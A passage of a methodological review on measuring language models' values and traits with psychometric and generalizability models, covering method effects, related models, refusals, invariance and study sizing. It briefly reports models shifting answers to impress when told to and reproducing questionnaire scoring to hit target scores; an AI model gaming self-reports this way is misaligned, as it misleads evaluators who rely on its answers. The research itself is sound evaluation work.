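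These correlations are much higher than the −0.067 between formats across 25 language models without personas. Part of the gap comes from the choice of methods, since Serapio-García and colleagues' questionnaires are both rating scales. But the earlier study of user simulators, which play assigned characters, also found an average correlation of 0.73 for the same trait across methods. If a prompt describes one persona as outgoing and another as shy, any method that picks up the description will separate the two, so the methods will agree. Such agreement is good evidence that a language model can play a part consistently, but we can learn little from it about how the model answers without a persona.

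Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared language model personas with the people they were supposed to represent. They had answers from 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 items about work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. They gave 37 models profiles of 100 of these employees, including age, job role and sector, and asked the models to answer as those people. The questionnaires do not measure values, but a study of values could easily have the same problems.

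The simulated employees used less of the response scale. The answers of one simulated employee had a standard deviation of 0.79 across items, compared with 1.19 for a real one. The simulated answers also made different scales look too similar. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which uses two kinds of correlation from Campbell and Fiske's matrix:

ratio = average correlation between items from two different scales / geometric mean of the average correlations within each scale

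In the earlier example with several wordings per question, the ratio for two values measured by one method would be 0.358/0.76 = 0.47. This equals the correlation between their cell factors, because dividing by the agreement within each scale corrects for noise. A common rule is that two scales are not distinct if the ratio reaches 0.85. The ratio reached 0.85 for an average of 67% of the pairs of scales in the language models' answers, and for 33% in the real employees' answers.

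Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė warn that overly coherent answers can also inflate reliability. On the one scale they used to compare reliability, though, the language models' internal consistency differed from the human value of 0.92 by only 0.02 to 0.08, so a researcher who checked only internal consistency would have found little wrong.

They suspect that a language model turns a detailed profile into a single impression, such as "hardworking", and answers every item to match. The main analysis used one prompt for all 68 items, which may encourage this. In a smaller experiment with five models, splitting the items into 12 prompts changed the scores considerably, by a standardised difference of up to 1.26. They analysed the scales' structure only for the single prompt, so it is not known whether splitting also makes the scales more distinct.

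Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's results also show why a congruence coefficient needs a baseline. For the engagement questionnaire, the language models' factors had an average congruence of 0.86 with the human factors. The average was still 0.76 when they shuffled the item labels, and ten of the 37 models did not score significantly higher than that. This can happen when most items load on a factor in the same direction, because any pairing of the loadings then looks similar. For the work-performance questionnaire, the average was 0.83 and the shuffled average was only 0.37, which is much more convincing evidence that the factors are similar.

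Even a human-like factor structure would be hard to interpret. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also built a statistical generator from the answers of the other 163 employees. It reproduces how often people chose each answer and how the items correlate, without using a language model. It scored 0.82 on an overall measure of similarity to the human data, compared with 0.81 for the best language model and 0.89 for the real answers of the 100 employees. The language models had not seen the 163 employees' answers, so they must have learned from other text which answers tend to go together. A factor that appears across personas may therefore reflect what a language model has learned about people rather than its own priorities.

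### Evidence on values

No published study appears to have fitted a CT-CM, CT-CU or CT-C(M−1) model to language models' value scores. The matrix in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* cannot be used to fit one, because its two questionnaires measure different traits in the same format.

Plisiecki and colleagues ran a factor analysis of Schwartz's values across language models, as a step towards their summary scores. Thirty-five models gave complete answers to the 30 items, and a comparison with random data supported three factors, far fewer than Schwartz's ten values. Language models may still differ in more than three ways, because with so few respondents only the strongest factors stand out from chance.

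Song and colleagues compared different methods within each language model, but did not run a factor analysis. The correlation between the 40-item questionnaire and the reply probabilities averaged 0.31 but differed widely between models. It was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B. Each correlation is based on only ten values, so some of the difference may be chance.

In all eight language models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the reply probabilities than in the questionnaire. A factor model of correlations across language models would miss any part of these shifts that all the models share. Most of the other shifts differed from model to model, so researchers could not correct the questionnaire scores with one adjustment for all models.

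Song and colleagues also gave the models demographic personas. The personas changed the questionnaire answers in ways that match differences between real groups of people, but did not change the reply probabilities in these ways. For the same models and personas, a factor analysis across personas could therefore show human-like values in the questionnaire answers and nothing comparable in the replies.

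The full factor model is hard to fit because these studies include few language models. Ten values measured by three methods give 30 scores per language model. With only 25 language models, some of those scores are exact linear combinations of the others, so ordinary maximum likelihood estimation fails. The study with 25 language models could fit a factor model to 100 statements only because it entered 15 runs of each language model as separate rows, although these rows still came from the same 25 respondents.

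## Which assumptions do language model outputs violate?

Twenty-five language models make a small sample for a factor analysis, and the effective sample is even smaller because many of them are related. Factor models and generalizability theory both assume that respondents are independent. Their assumptions about answers and questions also fit people better than language models. Researchers can fix some violations by using a different statistical model and others only by collecting different data, but a few have no good fix.

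### Related language models

Two language models will tend to have similar scores if they learned from the same text, if one learned from answers the other wrote, or if both started from the same base model. A base model is trained only to predict text, and developers then train it further.

Survey researchers measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for clusters of equal size:

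design effect = 1 + correlation within clusters × (cluster size − 1)

Suppose 25 language models come from five families of five, and scores correlate at 0.5 within a family. The design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the variance of an average score is three times what it would be with independent models. The 25 models therefore estimate an average about as precisely as 8 independent ones would.

Resemblance within families affects correlations between values less. If both values show the same resemblance, the design effect is roughly 1 + 0.5² × 4 = 2, and the 25 models provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. Even so, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.41 in the invented matrix widens from [0.02, 0.69] to roughly [−0.20, 0.79].

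The estimates change little. In this example, the estimated variance between language models would be only about 8% too low on average. The main error is that standard errors are too small and chi-square is too large, so researchers will find too many significant factors and reject too many adequate factor models.

The 0.5 is a guess, but some correlations measured on other tasks are close to it. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.65 on benchmark data for three pairs of a base model and its further-trained version. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), the answers of five language models correlated at about 0.52, which made the five equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

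These figures probably overstate the problem, because they include agreement that all language models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions, although three companies built them. Shared agreement of this kind is part of the average for each question, so only the extra resemblance within a model family makes the models' deviations from that average dependent.

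*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of 349 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found too. A sample of only the strongest models may therefore contain fewer differences to analyse.

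For values, the closest evidence comes from reward models, which score answers during a language model's training and are meant to represent human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared how ten reward models built on Llama or Gemma scored one-word answers to prompts such as what the greatest thing ever is. Those built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when the training data and procedure were identical. Since these two groups of words resemble achievement and benevolence, a factor that seems to contrast those values could partly reflect the difference between Llama and Gemma.

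Researchers can add family as a level in the variance model, or resample whole families when they calculate intervals. This corrects the overconfidence, but it can't produce more independent models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) studied 21 models from six companies, which would provide about as much information as 8 independent models if scores correlated at 0.5 within a company. Developers also don't always disclose how models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though no relationship between them had been publicly stated.

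### Coarse and identical answers

The usual factor and variance models treat scores as continuous and assume the same error variance for every respondent. But language models choose from a few options and often choose the same one every time. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tried giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a personality questionnaire without personas. Most items showed no variance at any of three temperatures, including 1.

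It is easy to mistake zero variance for perfect measurement. An ordinal factor model shows why it isn't. This kind of model assumes that a continuous tendency lies behind each answer and that thresholds divide the tendency into the available options. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, use a common version, the graded response model:

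probability of answering k or higher = 1 / (1 + e^−(tendency − threshold for k))

The tendency is the loading of the item times the respondent's position on the trait. Suppose that the threshold for answering 6 on a security item is 2:

| Tendency | Chance of answering 6 | Chance of ten 6s in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 98.2% | 83% |
| 8 | 99.8% | 98% |

The last two language models differ as much in tendency as the first two, but each will probably give the answer 6 ten times. A researcher would then estimate no sampling noise and no difference between them. The noise estimate is nearly right, but the questionnaire did not measure the difference.

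Coarse answers also weaken correlations. If two tendencies correlate at 0.5 and the researcher records only whether each is above its median, the answers correlate at 0.33. Items with similar averages tend to correlate more strongly than items with different averages, which can produce a factor that reflects how easy the items are to agree with. Ordinal factor models largely correct this by estimating the correlations between the tendencies, but they need enough answers in every category, which 25 respondents rarely provide. Averaging several answers gives finer scores but doesn't remove the ceiling.

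Logit-scale variance models apply the same idea to variance components. For a choice between yes and no, they add up the effects on the logarithm of the odds:

log odds of yes = grand mean + shared effects + language model + language model × value + language model × method + ...

The sampling noise then follows from the probability and needs no separate component. An answer that is yes half the time has a variance of 0.25, and one that is yes 95% of the time has a variance of 0.0475, so the error variance can differ between answers. To express the components as shares, researchers usually assign the noise a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale. If the language model components add up to 3.29, half the variance in a single answer's tendency is noise. These shares cannot be compared with shares calculated from raw scores.

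Neither kind of model can estimate the tendency of a respondent whose answers are all identical, because the best-fitting value is infinite. A Bayesian analysis gives a finite estimate, but it depends heavily on the researcher's prior. It is better to ask a harder question, such as one that compares the security portrait with a close competitor. If the software reports option probabilities, the researcher can also read the 98.2% and 99.8% directly.

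A reliability coefficient can also be low merely because the respondents barely differ, which may be why Hung's was low. In Zhu's simulations, a language model graded answers with a constant error rate of 4.72%, but the internal consistency of its grades rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the scores alongside any reliability coefficient.

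### Scores that sum to a constant

If a forced-choice questionnaire covers ten values and counts how often a language model chooses each, the ten scores always add up to the same total. If each score has a variance of 1, then that variance and the score's nine correlations with the others must add up to zero, so the average correlation is −1/9, or about −0.11. For k values, the average is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three values.

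The true relationships between values can't change the average correlation between the scores. If all ten values correlated equally, the scores would correlate at −0.11 whether the true correlation was 0, 0.3 or 0.9. These negative correlations may look like conflicts between values in a factor model, which is especially misleading because Schwartz's theory predicts some conflicts. The usual estimation method also fails with all ten scores, because any nine of them determine the tenth. Leaving one out lets the software run, but the correlations among the other nine remain distorted. Centring each language model's ratings on their average, as Schwartz recommends for people, creates the same constraint.

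Okada and colleagues explain that such scores don't support valid comparisons between respondents and recommend a Thurstonian item response model instead. This model gives every statement a utility, equal to its loading times the respondent's position on the trait. The respondent tends to prefer the statement with the higher utility:

preference for the right-hand statement = (utility of right − utility of left) / √2

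Thresholds then convert the preference into an answer, as in the graded response model. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues' Thurstonian model estimates utilities within one language model and doesn't connect them to traits that several respondents share.

The item response model can recover overall levels only if the loadings differ. Suppose language model A is at 2 on security and 1 on achievement, and B is at 1 and 0. If both statements in a pair have a loading of 1, the difference in utility is 1 for both models, so it doesn't show that A is higher on both values. If the achievement statement in another pair has a loading of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 for A and 1 for B. A statement that describes the opposite of a value helps even more, because its loading is negative and the difference in utility then adds the levels of the two values. Schwartz's portraits don't include such statements,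 so they may give only weak information about overall levels.

Okada and colleagues tested the approach on nine language models playing 50 personas with known personality profiles. The models either rated 60 statements or compared them in 30 pairs, each with two statements of similar social desirability. The researchers instructed them to answer once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress produced a significant flattering shift in all 45 combinations of language model and trait when the models rated statements, but in 4 of 45 when they compared pairs.

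The scores from the pairs still mostly correlated at 0.5 or more with the assigned profiles. Scores from the ratings often correlated more strongly, but they were based on twice as many answers. Two of the nine respondents, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had supplied the desirability ratings used for the matching, so the matching may have suited them unusually well. The repair seems to work for personas, which a researcher can produce in large numbers, but estimating 60 loadings would be much harder with 25 language models as the respondents.

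### Methods that multiply

Both statistical families add the effect of a method to the effect of a value. Schmitt and Stults describe an alternative that Browne published in 1984, the composite direct-product model, which multiplies them:

correlation between two scores = reliable share × correlation between the values × correlation between the methods

If the scores share a value or a method, the corresponding correlation is 1. This model fits the invented matrix perfectly, with a reliable share of 0.929, a correlation of 0.385 between values and one of 0.441 between methods:

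- same value, different method: 0.929 × 0.441 = 0.41
- different value, same method: 0.929 × 0.385 = 0.358
- different value, different method: 0.929 × 0.385 × 0.441 = 0.158

With one score per combination of value and method, a researcher therefore can't tell whether value and method effects add or multiply in this example. Testing several wordings shows which is right. If the unreliable part of each score is specific to a single wording and sample, the direct-product model predicts that two wordings of the same question will correlate at 0.929, but in the example they correlate at 0.76.

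Unequal relationships between values would also help. Suppose that, within one method, benevolence correlates at 0.6 with a similar value and at 0 with achievement. If changing the method for one of the scores halves every correlation, these become 0.3 and 0. An additive model with equal method effects would expect both to fall by the same amount. Fitted to such data, it would predict too much correlation between unrelated values that share a method and too little between related ones. (If a method merely doubles the differences between language models, the ordinary factor model can handle it with larger loadings.)

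The evidence from people is mixed. Browne's direct-product model gave an interpretable summary of one of Campbell and Fiske's own matrices, although a significance test rejected it. Jöreskog's additive analysis of the same matrix needed method factors that made little sense. No study of language models' values appears to have fitted the direct-product model. A researcher with enough respondents could fit both models to half of the sample and see which better predicts the correlations in the other half. Schmitt and Stults recommend this check for competing factor models in general.

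### Refusals and unusable answers

Language models sometimes refuse a question or answer in a form that the scoring software can't read. Maximum likelihood can allow for these missing answers if they are "missing at random", which means that the chance of a gap depends only on information the researcher has, such as the elicitation method. The assumption fails if a gap depends on the answer the model would have given. For example, a model trained to be cautious may refuse questions about danger, and the same caution would give it a high score on security.

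Some studies replace missing or unreadable answers with the neutral midpoint of the scale. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which compares language models with Swiss politicians, kept 66 of the 72 models it queried and did this for unreadable answers in its main comparison. Sühr and colleagues did the same for missing answers. In a study of political positions, this makes a language model look more centrist than its readable answers alone would.

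Scoring each refusal as the midpoint, 3.5, can cause a large error. If a language model would average 5.5 out of 6 on security but refuses 40% of the questions, its score falls to 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 4.7. Models that often refuse also get similar middling scores on every value, which can look like a method factor. Excluding such models instead, as Hung did in some cases, may remove the most cautious respondents and reduce the differences on security.

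Missing scores can also cluster by question. In Zhu's study, the grading model's output was unreadable for 30 of 210 answers, and all 30 came from three of the 15 questions. Two of those questions had no readable scores at all, which the overall rate of 14% doesn't show.

A researcher can model refusals as an outcome alongside the scores, but this requires an assumption about why the models refuse. A simpler check is to fill in every missing answer with the lowest possible score, then with the highest. If the answered questions average 5.5, the security score lies between 3.7 and 5.7 when 40% of the questions are refused, and between 5.28 and 5.53 when 5% are. The problem is therefore small enough to manage when refusals are rare, but the conclusion depends on guesses about the missing answers when they are common.

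### Prompts and methods that nobody drew at random

The wordings in a study are rarely the random sample that generalizability theory assumes. Researchers usually write a few themselves or ask a language model for paraphrases, so the wordings may be too similar. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found this problem in widely used benchmarks, where treating all prompts as independent overstated the effective sample size.

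In the invented example, the wording component is 0.12. Suppose a researcher paraphrases one sentence ten ways, and half of each language model's reaction to the wording is to features all ten paraphrases share. She will estimate a wording component of 0.06 and expect an error variance of 0.006 when she averages over the ten. But the shared 0.06 doesn't average out, so the true error variance is 0.066, eleven times as large. The shared part is counted in the interaction between language model, value and method, where it looks like a reaction to the method. Deliberately choosing unusual prompts has the opposite effect, making her overestimate the wording component.

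Researchers can fix this problem fairly simply for wordings by describing which prompts would count as substitutes, having several people write them independently, and drawing a random sample. They can't do the same for elicitation methods, because nobody has a list of methods to draw from, so they still have to choose whether to treat methods as fixed or random.

### Do the questions mean the same thing to every respondent?

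Comparing scores makes sense only if the same score means the same thing for each respondent. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance. Its strict form requires that two respondents with the same position on a trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Factor analysts also distinguish weaker forms. Metric invariance requires the same loadings in every group, so that a given difference in the trait changes the answers by the same amount. Scalar invariance requires the same intercepts as well. Without it, groups can differ in their average scores even if they don't differ in the trait. The strictest of these forms also requires equal error variances.

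A tendency to agree is one way to violate scalar invariance. Sühr and colleagues measured it by comparing answers to items such as "I am extraverted" with answers to reversed items such as "I am introverted", after scoring both in the same direction. On a five-point scale, the average difference was close to zero in more than a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. If agreement raises both kinds of answer equally, a difference of 1.5 means a questionnaire without reversed items overstates every trait by 0.75. Centring would remove this shift if it was the same for all items, but it can't correct unequal loadings.

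Sühr and colleagues had three language models answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as 100 different personas. In people's answers, the items form five groups, one for each trait, but none of the models' answers showed that structure. Internal consistency did not reveal this difference, because GPT-4's averaged at least 0.90, compared with 0.87 in people.

The fit statistics are less clear than the pattern of loadings. A factor model with all five traits had a CFI of 0.53 to 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.71 for people, though the human figure came from a different questionnaire. When each trait had its own factor model, GPT-4 fitted about as well as people did. All these figures are below the usual standard. Because no factor model fitted the language models acceptably, Sühr and colleagues couldn't run the formal test, which compares loadings and intercepts between groups. Their results are good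 evidence against treating these personas' scores like human scores, but the models are now old.

A study that ranks language models on security needs invariance between the models more than similarity to people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise this issue for AI evaluations generally, because researchers give the same tests to thousands of models. The earlier item "I seek out pleasure in life" may not be invariant, because only some models may treat it as inapplicable to software.

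This violation is hard to repair because a researcher with one row of data per language model can't estimate separate loadings for each model. Personas provide more rows, but the loadings then describe how a language model plays characters. She can at least check whether a few items rank the models very differently from the other items for the same value, and repeat the analysis without them. That would not detect a misunderstanding that affects every item for a value. Behaviour that requires no self-description, such as advice to users, would be a better check.

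### Recognised questionnaires and changing models

Repeating a questionnaire is informative only if the respondent doesn't simply reproduce what it has learned about the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 language models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall items accurately, reproduce the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

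This shows that the models can do it when asked, but not that they do it in an ordinary study. If they do, answers to the items for one value will agree too closely, as will scores from two well-known questionnaires about the same values, and the scores will look more valid than they are. Making the items less obvious, as Song and colleagues did, may help a little. Using new, unpublished items is a more thorough fix, although it may stop working once the items appear online and developers train on them.

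The model being tested can also change during a study. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the online addresses where programs send prompts, hourly for more than four months. It detected 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. At that rate, a researcher who used 25 endpoints for a month should expect about one change. The study couldn't confirm what had changed, and a shift in output probabilities may not affect value scores.

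A model's name is weak evidence that two outputs came from the same configuration. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the configuration behind a dated model name can change even though the provider considers it the same model. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), honest providers also apply undocumented temperature scaling, repetition penalties and default system prompts. Two services that offer the same model at the same temperature setting may therefore produce different amounts of sampling noise.

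A model update will look like an effect of the elicitation method, rather than noise, if a researcher collects all the ratings before it and all the forced choices after it. Alternating the methods throughout data collection keeps an update from coinciding with a change of method.

She can also repeat a few test prompts to detect an update. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a way to do this using few tokens, by searching for prompts on which even tiny changes to a model noticeably alter the output, and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints. If the model's weights are public, she can avoid the problem by downloading a copy and keeping the software fixed. This would often help, since 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected such models.

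## How should a study be sized, fitted and reported?

Suppose a researcher wants to compare 25 language models on Schwartz's ten values, using four elicitation methods, five wordings of each question and three samples of each wording. If each score takes one call (one prompt sent to one language model), she needs 25 × 10 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 15,000 calls. If the forced-choice method compared all 45 pairs of values, the total would be about 28,000.

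### What 15,000 calls can estimate

The components of a variance model come from mean squares. If the effects are normally distributed, the standard error of a mean square, relative to its size, is about √(2/df), where df is its degrees of freedom. In this plan the calls divide very unevenly:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24 | 29% |
| Language model × value | 216 | 10% |
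| Language model × method | 72 | 17% |
| Language model × value × method | 648 | 6% |
| Language model × wording | 3,840 | 2% |
| Sample | 10,000 | 1% |

Two thirds of the calls go towards measuring sampling noise very precisely, but the estimate of differences between language models has only 24 degrees of freedom. The relative standard error of that estimate would be 71% with five language models and 20% with 50. The formula for this error doesn't include the number of calls per model.

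The component is less certain than its mean square. With the variances of the invented example, the language model component is 0.158 and its standard error would be about 0.07. Taking 15 samples per wording instead of three would raise the number of calls to 75,000 but barely change the standard error.

The next table shows three ways to allocate up to 15,000 calls. The coefficient is for ranking language models on one value and treats methods as random. The intervals assume that the models are independent.

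| Language models | Samples per wording | Calls | Ranking coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15,000 | 0.81 | 0.23 to 0.98 |
| 25 | 3 | 15,000 | 0.81 | 0.65 to 0.91 |
| 50 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.88 |

Fifty language models with one sample each give the narrowest interval and cost a third less, but the researcher would still need a second sample per wording to separate the effect of wording from chance. All of these intervals are wider when the language models are related.

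Adding methods makes the scores more consistent, whereas adding language models only makes the estimate of the coefficient more precise. In the second design, reactions to the methods account for about 92% of the error variance, so using eight methods instead of four would raise the coefficient from 0.81 to about 0.90.

The plan is better suited to profiles, meaning which values each language model favours relative to the others. The profile coefficient would be 0.85, with a narrow interval of 0.81 to 0.88 because the language model × value interaction has 216 degrees of freedom. That interval is somewhat optimistic, since scores on related values tend to be correlated and so provide less separate evidence than the formula assumes.

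When a study includes few language models, its estimate of a generalizability coefficient can be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 responses from six language models on four safety tests, with and without scaffolds. A scaffold is software around a language model that might, for example, split a task into parts and combine the answers. The generalizability coefficient for an overall safety score was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

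If the six language models are the respondents and the four tests are the facet, the usual formula gives an interval from 0 to 0.88, almost the same as the published one. The formula doesn't use the 60,112 figure. Gringras concludes that nobody should decide whether to release a language model based on this score alone. That seems right, although an interval this wide doesn't establish that the score is unreliable either.

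### Total Evaluation Error

A small pilot can help a researcher decide how to spend the rest of her budget. The most detailed guide to doing this with language models is Messing's Total Evaluation Error framework, from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The framework covers pipelines in which models answer test questions or label texts, not the values that models hold. Its "ideology ratings", for example, are judgements of how conservative a text is.

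Messing applies generalizability theory to a pipeline's average score, such as the share of responses that are safe. The variance model has effects for the item (usually the text being judged), the wording of the instructions, the temperature and the judge, as well as their two-way interactions. Items and wordings are random, while temperatures and judges are fixed. For N items, V wordings, M judges and R repetitions, the main parts of the error variance are:

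error variance = item/N + wording/V + judge/M + item × judge/(N × M) + residual/(N × V × M × R)

The usual standard error divides the standard deviation of the scores by √N, which is wrong for error from the choice of wording and judge because adding items doesn't reduce it. In one of Messing's simulations, with a single wording, judge and temperature, the usual 95% interval contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% with 2,000. These percentages aren't typical, because Messing rescaled the error components to make the pattern easy to see. But the interval generally contains the true average less often as items are added, because it narrows around an average that the choice of wording and judge has already shifted.

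The test on real data used 150 free-text responses on political topics. Three language models rated each response under five wordings and three temperatures, with eight repetitions, which took 54,000 calls. Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of model, wording and temperature as if it were the whole study and checked whether its interval contained the average over all 45.

| Task | Usual interval | Interval with all sources |
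|---|---|---|
| Ideology ratings | 49% | 93% |
| Safety judgements | 80% | 93% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 93% | 93% |

Ignoring the other sources of error therefore reduced coverage on the ideology ratings from 93% to 49%. It made no difference for the multiple-choice questions, where each tested language model had its own average as the target and wording mattered little for two of the three models. The 93% is weaker evidence that the intervals would work for new judges, because the variance components and the target average come from the same three judges. If all three shared a bias, the intervals would be centred on the wrong value and the test wouldn't detect it.

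Messing left one set of results out of this comparison. When the judges chose the more conservative of two responses instead of rating them one at a time, one judge picked the first response 5–15% of the time, another 22–34% and the third 55–71%. Even the wider intervals contained the overall average only 31% of the time. Messing explains that this average combines three incompatible answers, so a wider interval can't make it meaningful. A researcher who averages a language model's self-ratings with its free-text behaviour may have the same problem, and should look at each method's average first.

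### What a pilot can and can't settle

To test whether a pilot would have been enough, Messing took a subset of the ideology data with 30 items, three wordings and five repetitions. This subset used 4,050 calls and cost about $16, compared with $75 for the full study. The error variance projected from it was within 5.8% of the full study's for the pairwise choices, but 25.5% too low for the ratings. In both cases the pilot put the main components in the right order. A fresh pilot might do worse, because this one was part of the data it was supposed to predict.

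The projections for the ratings were clear enough to act on. Doubling the number of items would cut the error variance by 39%, using a single judge would raise it by 23%, and adding five repetitions would change it almost not at all. In simulations that compared adding wordings with adding repetitions, the advice from a pilot was right more than 90% of the time when one option was clearly better, but close to chance when the two were nearly equal. Choosing the wrong option then matters little for precision, since both give about the same result.

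Messing's pilot saves money mainly by using fewer items. A pilot for a study of values should keep as many language models as possible, because differences between models are the hardest part to estimate. Testing all 25 models on ten values with four methods, two wordings and two samples would take 4,000 calls.

The variance components can also depend on the measurement scale. In the safety data, 94% of the judgements were "safe". On the probability scale, the item × judge interaction, which reflects judges' disagreements about particular responses, made up 44% of the variance. When Messing refitted the data on the logit (log-odds) scale, that share rose to 87% and the residual fell from 28.5% to 1.8%.

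The 87% needs careful interpretation. With the residual fixed at about 3.29, these shares imply an item × judge variance of about 159, or a standard deviation of nearly 13. An effect of that size moves a judge from even odds to saying "safe" 99.9997% of the time. Estimates this large are typical when a judge gives the same answer to a response every time. As Messing concludes, the interaction is the largest component on both scales, but Messing also warns that the exact shares don't transfer to other scales or to data with a different proportion of safe responses.

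The interaction's share was about 38% on both scales for the pairwise choices, where the answers were less lopsided. Value scores that pile up at 6 out of 6 are more like the safety data, so researchers with such scores should report the components on both scales.

### Decisions to make before collecting the data

The researcher first has to choose the object of measurement, which determines whether she needs the ranking, profile or absolute coefficient. She also has to decide which wordings count as substitutes and whether her conclusion is limited to these four methods. If she makes these choices after seeing the results, she may be tempted to pick whatever gives the highest coefficient.

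She can then simulate the study. aiEvalR's *The Generalizability-Theory Core*, a guide to a package for the statistics program R, gives a simple example with 20 tasks, three prompts, two language models and two runs. Its code draws the effects at random with standard deviations of 1 for tasks, 0.5 for prompts, 0.3 for models, 0.2 for runs and 0.5 for the remainder, then estimates the variance components from the simulated scores. With these standard deviations, the true absolute coefficient is 0.86 for the full design and 0.61 for one prompt, one model and one run.

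But one simulated dataset is only a demonstration. With three prompts, the relative standard error of the prompt mean square is 100%, so the estimate could easily be far from the true value. The simulated data also contain no interactions, which a simulation for a study of values has to include.

For the 15,000-call plan, the researcher could simulate 1,000 datasets in which every method measures the same values equally well, and 1,000 in which the method has an effect of realistic size. Both sets should have the features of real data, including six-point scales, refusals and related language models. The datasets without a method effect show how much apparent disagreement the scoring alone produces. In Hung's simulation of this kind, an average of 28% of the language-model-specific preference seemed to change with the method. Those with an effect show how often the intervals contain the true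 components and how often the software fails.

A formula gives part of the answer without simulation. If language models had no overall reactions to the methods, and the other components were those of the invented example, the estimated language model × method component would usually be within 0.006 of zero. The true component in the example is 0.20, so a study of this size would almost certainly detect it. If the simulation gives a figure much larger than 0.006 when there is no effect, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as the coarse answer scale.

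### A variance model or a factor model?

The plan gives each language model 40 average scores, one for each combination of value and method. A CT-CM model of these scores has 171 parameters: 80 loadings, 51 correlations between factors and 40 uniquenesses. Twenty-five language models are far too few to estimate that many parameters, so the variance model, with its six components, is the only realistic choice.

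The generalizability model's main weakness is that it assumes equal loadings. A researcher who expects language models to differ more in their reactions to rating scales than to free text can estimate a separate language model × method component and a separate noise component for each method. For four methods, this adds six variances, compared with 80 loadings in the factor model. Each language model × method component would have only about 24 degrees of freedom, enough to detect a large difference between methods but not a small one.

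A factor model becomes realistic with more than 200 respondents, the number Marsh and colleagues recommend for their framework, and is worth fitting if the loadings differ substantially. The CT-C(M−1) model is suitable if one method is a natural reference; otherwise, separate factors for each combination are suitable. When the loadings are nearly equal, the variance model is better even in a large sample, because the CT-CM model's results are then ambiguous.

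With roughly 50 to 200 respondents, a small factor model with three values and three methods might work, and the simulation can show whether it recovers the loadings. These rough limits apply to independent respondents, and 200 independent language models would be hard to find. A study that large will nearly always use personas, so its results will describe how language models play characters.

### Fitting the model and calculating intervals

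A coefficient is a ratio of uncertain components, so it needs its own interval. In a Bayesian analysis, the researcher chooses a prior distribution for each component, and the software produces several thousand draws, each a set of component values compatible with the prior and the data. She calculates the coefficient for each draw, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, did this with 16 language models that rated mathematics lessons from classroom transcripts. They used three prompts: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that gave more detail about the rating scale. They analysed the models' errors, defined as the squared difference between a rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned. The relative coefficient for these errors was 0.66 ± 0.02, so different models and prompts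 tended to make large errors on the same lessons and aspects of teaching.

The shared effect of the prompts was much less certain. Its median share of the variance was 2%, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 58%, so with only three prompts the data can't rule out a large effect. Shared effects don't change the relative coefficient, but the absolute coefficient includes them and was lower, at 0.55. Hardy and Kim think another prompt is unlikely to bring a large improvement. They may be right, but three prompts are weak evidence, and two of them would count as different methods under Messing's rules.

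The prior matters most for components with few levels. Hardy and Kim gave every standard deviation a half-t prior, the positive half of a long-tailed bell curve, with a scale of 2.5. For value scores standardised to a variance of 1, this prior would put about 70% of its probability on standard deviations above 1, the total standard deviation of the scores. Data from only four methods might not outweigh the prior, though thousands of repeated samples easily would. A narrower prior makes more sense for such scores, and the researcher should refit the model with at least one alternative prior. Hardy and Kim also fitted their model by restricted maximum likelihood, which gave similar components in the same order.

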